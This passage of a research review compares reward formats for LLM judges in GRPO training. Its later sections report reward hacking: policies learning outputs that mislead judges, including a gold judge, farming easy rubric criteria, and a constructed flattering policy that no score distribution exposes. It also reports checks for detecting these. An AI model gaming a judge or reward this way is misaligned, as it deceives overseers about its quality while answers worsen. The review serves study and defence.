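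The printed prompts also order their outputs differently, which may affect the comparison. The true-false prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, while the graded prompt lists the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this order separately for verdicts and found that putting the verdict first usually produced better policies, especially with the weaker judge. Verdict-first training is therefore probably the fairer comparison for graded scores. The table averages the results over both policies and all four tests.

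| Judge | Verdict after explanation | Verdict before explanation | Graded score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 35.9 | 34.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.2 | 35.3 | 36.3 |

Graded scores lose to verdict-first training in all eight comparisons that use the weaker judge but win seven of the eight that use the stronger one. Their overall wins fall from 10 of 16 to 7 of 16, and the difference between the two judges becomes much clearer. These results suggest that a finer scale helps when the judge is good enough to use it and otherwise hurts.

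### Fewer ties did not always help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that graded scores help by breaking ties, so GRPO gets a signal from more pairs of answers. This is plausible, but their other experiments show that ties explain only part of the result.

With the weaker judge, putting the verdict before the explanation raised both the tie rate and the uniformity rate for both policies and both subjects. The resulting policies nevertheless scored higher on all eight tests. The most extreme case came from GPT-OSS-20B when it wrote no explanation at all. While it was training Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 34.8% and 6.2% when it explained its verdicts first. The policies trained without explanations scored 0.1 and 0.2 points higher on the two medical tests. (The tie figures cover the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not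 be typical of the other runs.)

A tie does no harm if the two answers are equally good, and breaking it at random only adds noise. The tie rate doesn't show whether the judge missed real differences or there were none.

### Measuring accuracy on two scales

Graded scores were not consistently more accurate either. Zhang and colleagues checked both formats against the combined judgments of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Graded scores were more accurate than pass-fail verdicts in three of four settings with the weaker judge, but less accurate in all four with the stronger judge.

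This is almost the reverse of the training results, where the stronger judge's graded scores were the ones that helped. However, the accuracy figures for the two formats aren't directly comparable. For verdicts, the reference is a majority vote, and each verdict is either right or wrong. For graded scores, the reference is the average of the three models' scores, and a score one point away from it still gets 90% of the credit. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would score at least 50% on this measure.

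Graded scores were more stable over repeated calls in seven of eight settings, but the stability measure also gives them partial credit for near matches. If a judge is undecided about a criterion and returns true half the time, two of its verdicts agree 50% of the time. If it is similarly undecided on a graded scale and returns 4 half the time and 6 the other half, its average agreement is 90%, so the graded format looks far more stable.

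A third measure is whether the judge's explanation supports its conclusion. Verdicts were more consistent with their explanations than graded scores were in seven of eight settings. A judge may find it easier to justify "not met" than to justify a 6 instead of a 7, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

### What a pass rate leaves out

There is a mathematical argument for including at least one grade between pass and fail, regardless of which format works better for training. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a comparison of a hidden score with a cutoff, so the pass rate is the share of scores above the cutoff.

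Suppose the scores on one criterion follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cutoff is τ. The pass rate is

Φ( (μ − τ) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cutoff. If one policy's mean is 1 point above the cutoff with a standard deviation of 1, and another policy's mean is 2 points above with a standard deviation of 2, both pass 84.1% of the time. The second policy is better on average and more erratic, but the pass rate shows neither difference.

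A second cutoff 1 point below the first creates a middle grade and separates the two policies.

| Grade | Mean +1, deviation 1 | Mean +2, deviation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Middle | 13.6% | 9.2% |
| Fail | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Adding a second cutoff lets us find the standard deviation in points because we know the distance between the cutoffs. The two cutoffs lie 1 and 2 standard deviations below the mean for the first policy, and 1 and 1.5 below it for the second. Since the cutoffs are 1 point apart, one standard deviation must be 1 point for the first policy and 2 points for the second.

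Cole calls a change from one such distribution to the other a stretch. It multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same factor, so no score crosses the cutoff and no verdict changes. For example, with a cutoff of 5, a stretch by one half changes the qualities of the four answers from the earlier example from 9, 8, 3 and 2 to 7, 6.5, 4 and 3.5. The good answers become worse and the bad ones better, but the verdicts are still pass, pass, fail and fail, so GRPO computes the same advantages.

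### The theorem

Cole's first theorem covers any number of criteria. It assumes that the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution before and after the change, and that the cutoffs stay fixed. If every criterion is pass-fail, each combination of verdicts has the same frequency under both distributions if and only if they differ by a stretch on each criterion, with a factor that can vary by criterion. If a criterion has three or more grades, its factor must be 1, which means no stretch.

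The proof extends the calculation above. Each criterion's pass rate determines how many standard deviations separate its mean from its cutoff. How often two criteria pass together then determines the correlation between their scores, because this frequency always rises with the correlation. Only each criterion's standard deviation remains unknown, and a second cutoff determines it.

Adding more pass-fail criteria therefore doesn't solve the problem. Each new criterion provides information about the answers, but it also has its own standard deviation, which can't be estimated from the verdicts. It also follows that a fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretch.

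The result depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Suppose the judge in the four-answer example grades anything from 4 up to 5 as partial. After the stretch, the third answer moves from 3 to 4 and becomes a partial, so its change is visible. The first answer falls from 9 to 7 but is still a pass, so its change is hidden. The middle grade reveals changes in the upper scores only if the distribution has a known shape that links the upper scores to the lower ones. Without that assumption, as Cole acknowledges, any change within a grade can stay hidden.

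### Tests on real judgments

To see how visible a stretch would be in practice, Cole trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems from MATH and college-level science problems from SciBench. A Qwen3.5-27B judge graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted the model to 8,192 early answers from each dataset, then stretched the fitted scores of one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases.

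None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution with pass-fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees, but all of them did with three grades. Given 1,024 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time on MATH and 97.7% on SciBench. The test used the exact original and stretched distributions. A developer watching a real training run would have to estimate the original and wouldn't know the stretched one, so detection would be less reliable.

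The assumption of fixed cutoffs didn't hold exactly. After accounting for ordinary improvement, Cole measured drift in the cutoffs of 0.236 on MATH and 0.203 on SciBench, compared with 0.029 and 0.037 expected from sampling noise. If the judge's cutoff for "partially met" moves during training, a change in the middle grade may come from the judge instead of the policy.

Cole also needed a model of ordinary improvement, so that a monitor could recognize departures from it. In this model, one shared factor, a kind of general quality, raises all the criteria together, some more than others. The model predicted how the share of each grade would change much better than an assumption of no change on MATH (an error of 0.119 against 0.322) and SciBench (0.076 against 0.314). It did worse than that assumption on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (0.142 against 0.106). Cole suggests that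 varied clinical tasks may improve one criterion at a time. The HealthBench result is a serious limitation for a monitor, because developers rely on judges most for open-ended tasks like these.

### A gain that no scale exposes

Even continuous scores can look the same whether a policy has improved or has only learned to please the judge. Suppose a policy learns a confident, flattering style that raises its scores on every criterion by exactly as much as better answers would. The scores then have the same distribution as after a real improvement, so telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers or a different judge.

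Cole used the fitted MATH model to construct an example with two hypothetical policies. One improves, while the other gets worse but raises every score by a matching amount. The model predicts that their accuracy differs by 18.25 percentage points. Yet each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades, from seven criteria with three grades each, occurs with the same frequency under both policies.

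Cole constructed both this example and the stretches, and doesn't claim that training produces them. Ten training runs that rewarded good presentation and penalized sound reasoning all differed visibly from ordinary improvement. Four searches through sampled answers found no natural case of exact blindness. One came fairly close, with the reward rising by 3.07 points and accuracy falling by 4.40, less than the 5-point loss Cole had set as the minimum for harm. In another, choosing answers for presentation alone raised accuracy by 5.66 points.

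Cole advises keeping at least three grades and checking gains against outside evidence. The argument is about what a developer can detect from the judge's output. Cole didn't compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three, so the case that more grades improve training still rests mainly on experiments like that of Zhang and colleagues.

### Trouble with the middle grade

Some developers have tried a middle grade between pass and fail, then dropped it. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Its developers first had a judge mark each rubric criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. They found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on the partial grade than on the other two.

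They therefore merged it into the others, always to the policy's disadvantage. Partial satisfaction of a desirable criterion counts as failure, and partial presence of a flaw counts as presence. A report that partially satisfies every desirable criterion thus earns no more than one that satisfies none. Cole warns against this same merging of 0.5 and 0.

StepFun expected clearer rewards and faster learning, but its account of the reward design gives no agreement figures and no comparison with a policy trained on three grades. StepFun also used PPO, in which a separate network estimates the expected reward, so its experience may not apply to GRPO.

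*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for similar research systems, also reports lower agreement with more grades. Agreement between human annotators and three strong judges, measured by macro F1, was 0.72–0.76 with two grades and 0.53–0.57 with three. Part of this drop comes from the measure, since random guessing among equally common grades would score 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. But the judges also covered less of the gap between guessing and a perfect score when there were three grades.

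Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *SoK* (2026), a survey on marking legal answers, finds that yes-or-no verdicts agree better than partial credit or finer labels. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) uses five-point scales with a description for each step, but switches to binary scales for some criteria because even human experts struggled to apply all five steps. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that, of the numeric ranges it compares, 0 to 5 gives the highest agreement between people and language models. This is some reason to doubt that the eleven steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were the best choice.

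Agreement is an imperfect guide, though, because merging two grades can never lower the share of cases in which two judges agree. If "partially" is merged with "not satisfied", judges who both chose "partially" still agree, and judges who were split between the two grades now agree as well. If all the grades were merged into one, the judges would always agree, but their verdicts would carry no information.

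Merging grades does not remove the difficult cases either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges gave pass-fail verdicts on rubric items that human experts had also marked. The judges agreed 89–98% of the time when the experts found an item violated, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts found it satisfied. The researchers attribute this mainly to different views of partial fulfillment. In the terms of the previous section, the gap between a judge's pass rates on good and bad answers was at most 0.47 and may have been as low as 0.11. Because the judges had only two grades, the disagreement over partial answers became a disagreement over whether they should pass.

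### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

If policies learn well from inaccurate verdicts, developers have less reason to want a finer scale. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured how well policies tolerate such errors, using twelve judges of very different quality. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks. Every judge returned pass-fail verdicts on weighted rubric criteria. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, supplied reference verdicts and scored the trained policies.

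The table shows some of the HealthBench results. Accuracy is a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts on hard tasks. The last column also includes easier tasks.

| Judge used in training | Accuracy | 8B policy, hard tasks | 1.7B policy, hard tasks | 1.7B policy, mixed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 26 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28 | 21 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 27 | 32 |
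| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 19 | 25 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| No training | | 16 | 8 | 29 |

On hard tasks, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 29 when trained with Qwen3 Next 80B as the judge and 28 with GPT-OSS-20B, although Qwen disagreed with the references on 35% of criteria and GPT-OSS on 19%. Training with the two Gemma judges produced equally good policies, although the judges' accuracy differed by six points. Scores varied even less on the financial tasks. Six of eight judges led to scores of 45 or 46, up from 23 without training, although their accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%.

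Plesner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on programming tasks by three of the same researchers, who flipped unit-test results at random. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the policy's score by only about one point.

Rubrics probably increase this tolerance because errors on different criteria partly cancel before GRPO uses the reward. If a rubric has twelve equally weighted criteria and each verdict is independently wrong 20% of the time, the error in the total reward has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a single verdict with the same error rate.

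This tolerance has limits. The smallest policy collapsed when trained with LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to random, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Policies of all three sizes also collapsed when trained with Qwen3 8B, despite that judge's 77% accuracy, and the researchers couldn't explain why. On the mixed tasks, the smallest policy scored 29 before training. Only three of the eleven judges tested with it raised that score, and seven lowered it.

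Accuracy matters, even though it doesn't predict the best judge. When Qwen3 8B is excluded, accuracy accounts for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge. How consistently a judge repeats its own verdicts accounts for less than 1%. This suggests that the extra stability of graded scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would matter little even if it were real.

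Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored, on average, one point below those trained with the best available judge in each comparison. Gemma's estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the frontier models. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results and ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds. They also didn't train any policy with a frontier judge from the reference panel, so the comparison can't show how much a policy would gain from more expensive verdicts.

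The study shows that pass-fail training can work despite many errors in the verdicts, which makes the cheaper format safer to use. However, none of the twelve judges gave graded scores, so the study did not compare the two formats, and graded training might tolerate errors equally well.

### Signal and noise on a finer scale

The table gives a rough estimate of how much random error a graded score can contain before a pass-fail verdict becomes the better signal. It compares error-free verdicts with a continuous score that has random error, assuming that the quality of answers in a large group follows a normal distribution. The last column gives the error variance, as a multiple of the variance in quality, at which both correlate equally well with quality.

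| Share of answers that pass | Correlation of the verdicts with quality | Error variance at which the score is no better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 84% | 0.66 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.27 | 12.9 |

When half the answers pass, a graded score is no more informative than pass-fail verdicts if its error variance exceeds 57% of the variance in quality. When nearly all the answers pass, even a very noisy score is more informative. This comparison favors verdicts because it assumes they contain no errors, although real ones do.

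Using three grades instead of two recovers much of the lost information. If a third of the answers fall into each grade and the judge makes no mistakes, the grades correlate with quality at 0.89, compared with 0.80 for two grades with half the answers in each. More grades can add at most 0.11, so the first extra grade adds the most, if the judge can apply it.

The advantage of graded scores also depends on how much the answers in a group differ in quality. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the answers' quality has one of 2 points, the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, and the graded score is clearly better. If the answers become so alike that their standard deviation falls to 0.5, the error variance is four times the quality variance, and GRPO magnifies mostly noise, as in the ArenaRL example. In the extreme case, all eight answers fully satisfy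 a criterion. A judge that returns true for all eight then correctly gives no signal, while one that wavers between 9 and 10 reinforces some answers and discourages others for no reason.

Before training, a developer can check whether the extra steps in a graded scale reflect real differences between answers by having the judge score several answers to the same prompt several times each. If the scores vary more between repeats of one answer than between different answers, the extra steps are mostly noise. The check doesn't detect systematic errors, such as giving partial credit for length.

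Another way to get a finer reward is to keep the pass-fail verdicts and split the criteria. "Explains the treatment and its risks" could become two criteria, so that an answer covering only the treatment passes one and fails the other. The judge no longer has to decide what counts as a partial pass. *SoK* reports some support for this from four law exams, in which the most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement but the most detailed output scale did not.

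*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a rubric's criteria like exam questions and infers an answer's quality from its whole pattern of binary verdicts. The verdicts were very repeatable, differing from the consensus of three calls only 1.27% of the time, although a judge can be consistently wrong.

Splitting criteria requires more calls to the judge. Marking them all in one call saves money but can undo the benefit of splitting them. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the weaker judge on science questions, the tie rate rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. The stronger judge's tie rate rose by at most 7 points, so it could probably handle a longer rubric in a single call.

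## Judge bias and reward hacking under each format

A judge's consistent bias toward a feature other than quality does more harm than random errors, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. The reward then rises while answer quality stays the same or falls, which is reward hacking. The strength of this bias depends partly on whether the judge chooses between two answers, ranks a list or evaluates one answer alone.

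### Making a worse answer more appealing

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared choices with scores using rewritten answers. They had a language model make answers more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering and agreeable, while keeping the facts, figures and any mistakes unchanged. Four open-weight judges then either chose between two answers, with ties allowed, or scored each answer from 1 to 7. For choices, the researchers combined each judge's probabilities from both answer orders to reduce position bias.

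One test used pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer a judge preferred, rewrote the other one and asked again. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. In a second test, the judge had to evaluate only whether two answers followed the formatting instructions in the prompt, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers followed all of them, so the correct result was a tie.

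| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, choices | Ties, scores | Ties, choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, about 35% of choices flipped, compared with 9% of scores. The three kinds of rewriting had similar effects, and the large judges were no steadier than the small ones. The judges hardly ever declared a tie between equally good answers, although the prompt allowed ties.

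Flips are measured against the judge's own earlier preference, so they are mistakes only if the rewriting left the quality unchanged. Some of the wordier rewrites, which had to read like an expert's work, may have been real improvements. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the test answers, and they didn't test judges that reason before answering.

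### Are scores steadier only because they are coarse?

Suppose a judge values an assertive tone at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Two equally good answers might score 6.0 and 6.3, which both round to 6. If the judge chooses directly between them, any difference is enough to pick a winner. The tie rates of 85–93% fit this explanation. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as averages weighted by the judge's probabilities, but such averages would almost never be identical, so the team presumably rounded the scores before counting ties.

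GRPO can undo the benefit of using scores instead of pairwise comparisons, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives 6.3 to the four assertive ones and 6.0 to the others. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same values that would result if the judge compared every pair and always picked the assertive answer. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would make every advantage zero, but it would also hide real differences in quality of the same size.

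Coarseness can't explain everything, however. In another test, one answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Both choices and scores usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, choices became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. Tone therefore outweighed broken instructions in many choices but seldom in scores. Rounding can hide a small bonus for tone, but it can't explain why scores still usually ranked the better answer first.

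Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern with fine-grained scores in *The Comparative Trap*. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. Scores were more accurate than choices, and ties do not explain the difference because the scores were weighted averages on a five-point scale. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right 78.1% of the time with scores and 68.0% with choices.

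The result reverses on ordinary answers. With the same weighted scores on a chat subset of RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 90.2% of the time when scoring answers and 93.9% when choosing between them. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7% and 88.0%). *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, also found that judges were more accurate when they saw both answers. The judge still gave each answer its own grade, so the gain came from seeing both answers and not from being asked to pick a winner.

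### Why comparison can magnify a surface difference

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge looking at two answers concentrates on whatever is easiest to compare. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two research engineers picks the more fluent speaker, although the other has stronger technical skills. A judge that reads one answer alone can compare it only with the instruction.

To examine this, they asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of its wrong decisions. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. So the judge often gave too little weight to flaws it had found, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

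*Peering Through Preferences* reports that human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but favored accuracy when they compared two answers directly, so comparison may not always magnify the effect of style on human judgments.

### Reading each answer alone before choosing

PRePair, which Jeong and colleagues proposed before the study by Tripathi and colleagues, addresses the same problem. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then reads both answers with their analyses and picks a winner. The table shows accuracy in percent.

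| Judge | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, choices | LLMBar, PRePair | MT-Bench, choices | MT-Bench, PRePair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

PRePair recovers most of what the weaker judges lose by comparing, at a cost of up to 3 points on ordinary answers. GPT-4o gains almost nothing, but it had little to recover. The paper's headline gain of 24.48% over six judges is an average of relative improvements, which comes to about 11 percentage points. (Even that is uncertain, because the paper gives two different baseline accuracies for Llama 3.1, 48.59% and 61.44%.)

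Analyzing each answer separately seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%. Each separate analysis can also be reused across comparisons, so a group of eight answers needs 8 analyses in addition to the 28 comparisons. Jeong and colleagues didn't train a policy with PRePair, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

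### Judged scores and gold scores during training

In all these tests, someone wrote misleading answers and gave them to a judge, whereas a policy in training searches for such answers itself over many thousands of attempts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers a policy finds this way.

One study used a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold-standard judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The study then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges returned a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three small policies with GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the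 judge gave each one. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts but was not used in policy training.

With judges that didn't reason, the judged score climbed until most policies received the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented the decline.

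With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, the gold score slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The difference is hard to predict from how well the judges agreed with the gold judge beforehand.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell while the judged score rose |
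| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell while the judged score rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Stayed low while the judged score rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Liu and colleagues found that the policy in the last row, which scored best, had learned outputs that mislead judges, including the gold judge. The policy used them consistently in more than 100 examples that the researchers read. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to warn against these outputs didn't solve the problem. Although the policy had trained only on single scores, its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge from another developer that compared answers in pairs. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers about 90% of the time.

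In a smaller experiment, 8-billion-parameter judges compared answers in pairs, and the policy's reward was its win rate within the group. The gold score again fell with the judge that didn't reason and rose with the one that did, and the successful policy again learned to mislead. Pairwise training took about six times as long, so the researchers didn't repeat it at a larger scale. Both scores and comparisons were open to reward hacking, and whether the judge reasoned made a more visible difference than the format did.

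More direct training evidence on the two formats comes from image generation and favors comparison. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a policy that drifted toward dark images when it trained directly on a reward model's scores. Converting the same scores into win rates within each group greatly reduced the drift. The reward model still scored every image separately, so the result supports relative rewards but provides little evidence about judges that see two answers side by side.

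### Collecting the easiest criteria

Pass-fail verdicts judge each answer on its own, but a rubric adds many verdicts together, and some criteria are much easier to satisfy than others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways policies exploit this.

The first depends on the judge's mistakes. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

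Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly passed only 10.3% of all medical criteria. That isn't directly comparable with the 65%, which covers only new passes, but it shows that an initial error rate can be a poor guide to what the policy will learn. In over a third of the wrong passes, the answer satisfied only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim that was merely on the same topic as the criterion.

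The second way works even with an accurate judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. Each configuration had only one training run.

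*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to summing the judge's verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on summed medical verdicts raised its rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern appeared in all three training runs. Answers became about four times as long, but cutting them by 42% didn't restore the lost quality.

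Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria. The policy makes the key medical decision correctly 10% of the time and satisfies each of two easy criteria 50% of the time. If the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria, raising any one of these rates by 50 percentage points adds 0.17 to the expected reward, and the easy ones take less effort to raise. If the reward is 1 only when all three criteria are met and 0 otherwise, the same increase adds 0.025 for an easy criterion and 0.125 for the key decision, assuming the three are independent.

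Grouping the original criteria this way, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which adds conditions that void a whole group, raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the physician-based score to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's 54.1. As with CGPO's constraints, a violation cancels credit earned elsewhere. The damage also depended on the subject. For writing and dialogue, two judges without rubrics preferred the policy trained on summed verdicts to the untrained one.

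### Position and company in a ranked list

Wang and colleagues, in their tests of judges' output probabilities, found the most position bias when a judge wrote out its list directly. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) finds that the order of the candidates changes rankings of recommended products and similar items. It adds that evening out the average advantage of each position isn't enough to make the rankings consistent.

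A judge's preference between two answers can also depend on the other answers in the list. Tripathi and colleagues gave Llama 3 judges two answers, A and B, along with a third, then replaced the third. The preference between A and B reversed in 7–11% of cases when the third answer came last and in 14–17% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, but the Plackett-Luce model assumes that a third answer never affects the odds between the other two.

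A policy can't exploit position bias if the list is shuffled. But if the order depends on the answers' content, such as shortest first, position bias rewards a property the policy can learn. None of these tests involved training, so the risk for rankings is an inference.

In a small test of pairwise choices, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favored the first of two answers on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 17. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges scoring answers by rubric are also sensitive to order within the prompt. Even with the least biased judge, using a fixed order instead of a balanced one changed the top-scoring answer for 21–38% of prompts.

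| Judge's output | What is easiest to exploit | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner label | A tone or style that the other answer lacks | Static tests. Training showed that policies can hack comparing judges, but didn't isolate style |
| Full ranking | Position, if it depends on content, and the effect of other answers | Static tests only |
| Pass-fail verdicts on a rubric | Easy criteria and partly met ones | Measured in training |
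| Graded score | Outputs that mislead the judge about the whole answer | Measured in training |

### Checks before and during training

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* recommends random shuffling, which reduces the effect of position bias, as does judging pairs in both orders. Neither method detects a preference for assertive answers, because an assertive answer stays assertive in any position.

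Some exploits are visible before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

During training, a separate evaluator can show whether the reward still tracks quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those used in training, with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The warning signs are a growing gap between their scores and a growing share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. *Peering Through Preferences* gives a reason to vary the evaluation format too, because models trained on rankings beat models trained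 on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. However, this check can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

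Held-out human labels are the strongest of these checks, but researchers often use another model to apply them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the held-out criteria and DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether each answer met them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders and found a macro F1 of 79–81 out of 100, similar to published agreement between human experts. That comparison can't rule out an exploit that misleads several models at once. Liu and colleagues found their exploit by reading the policy's answers.
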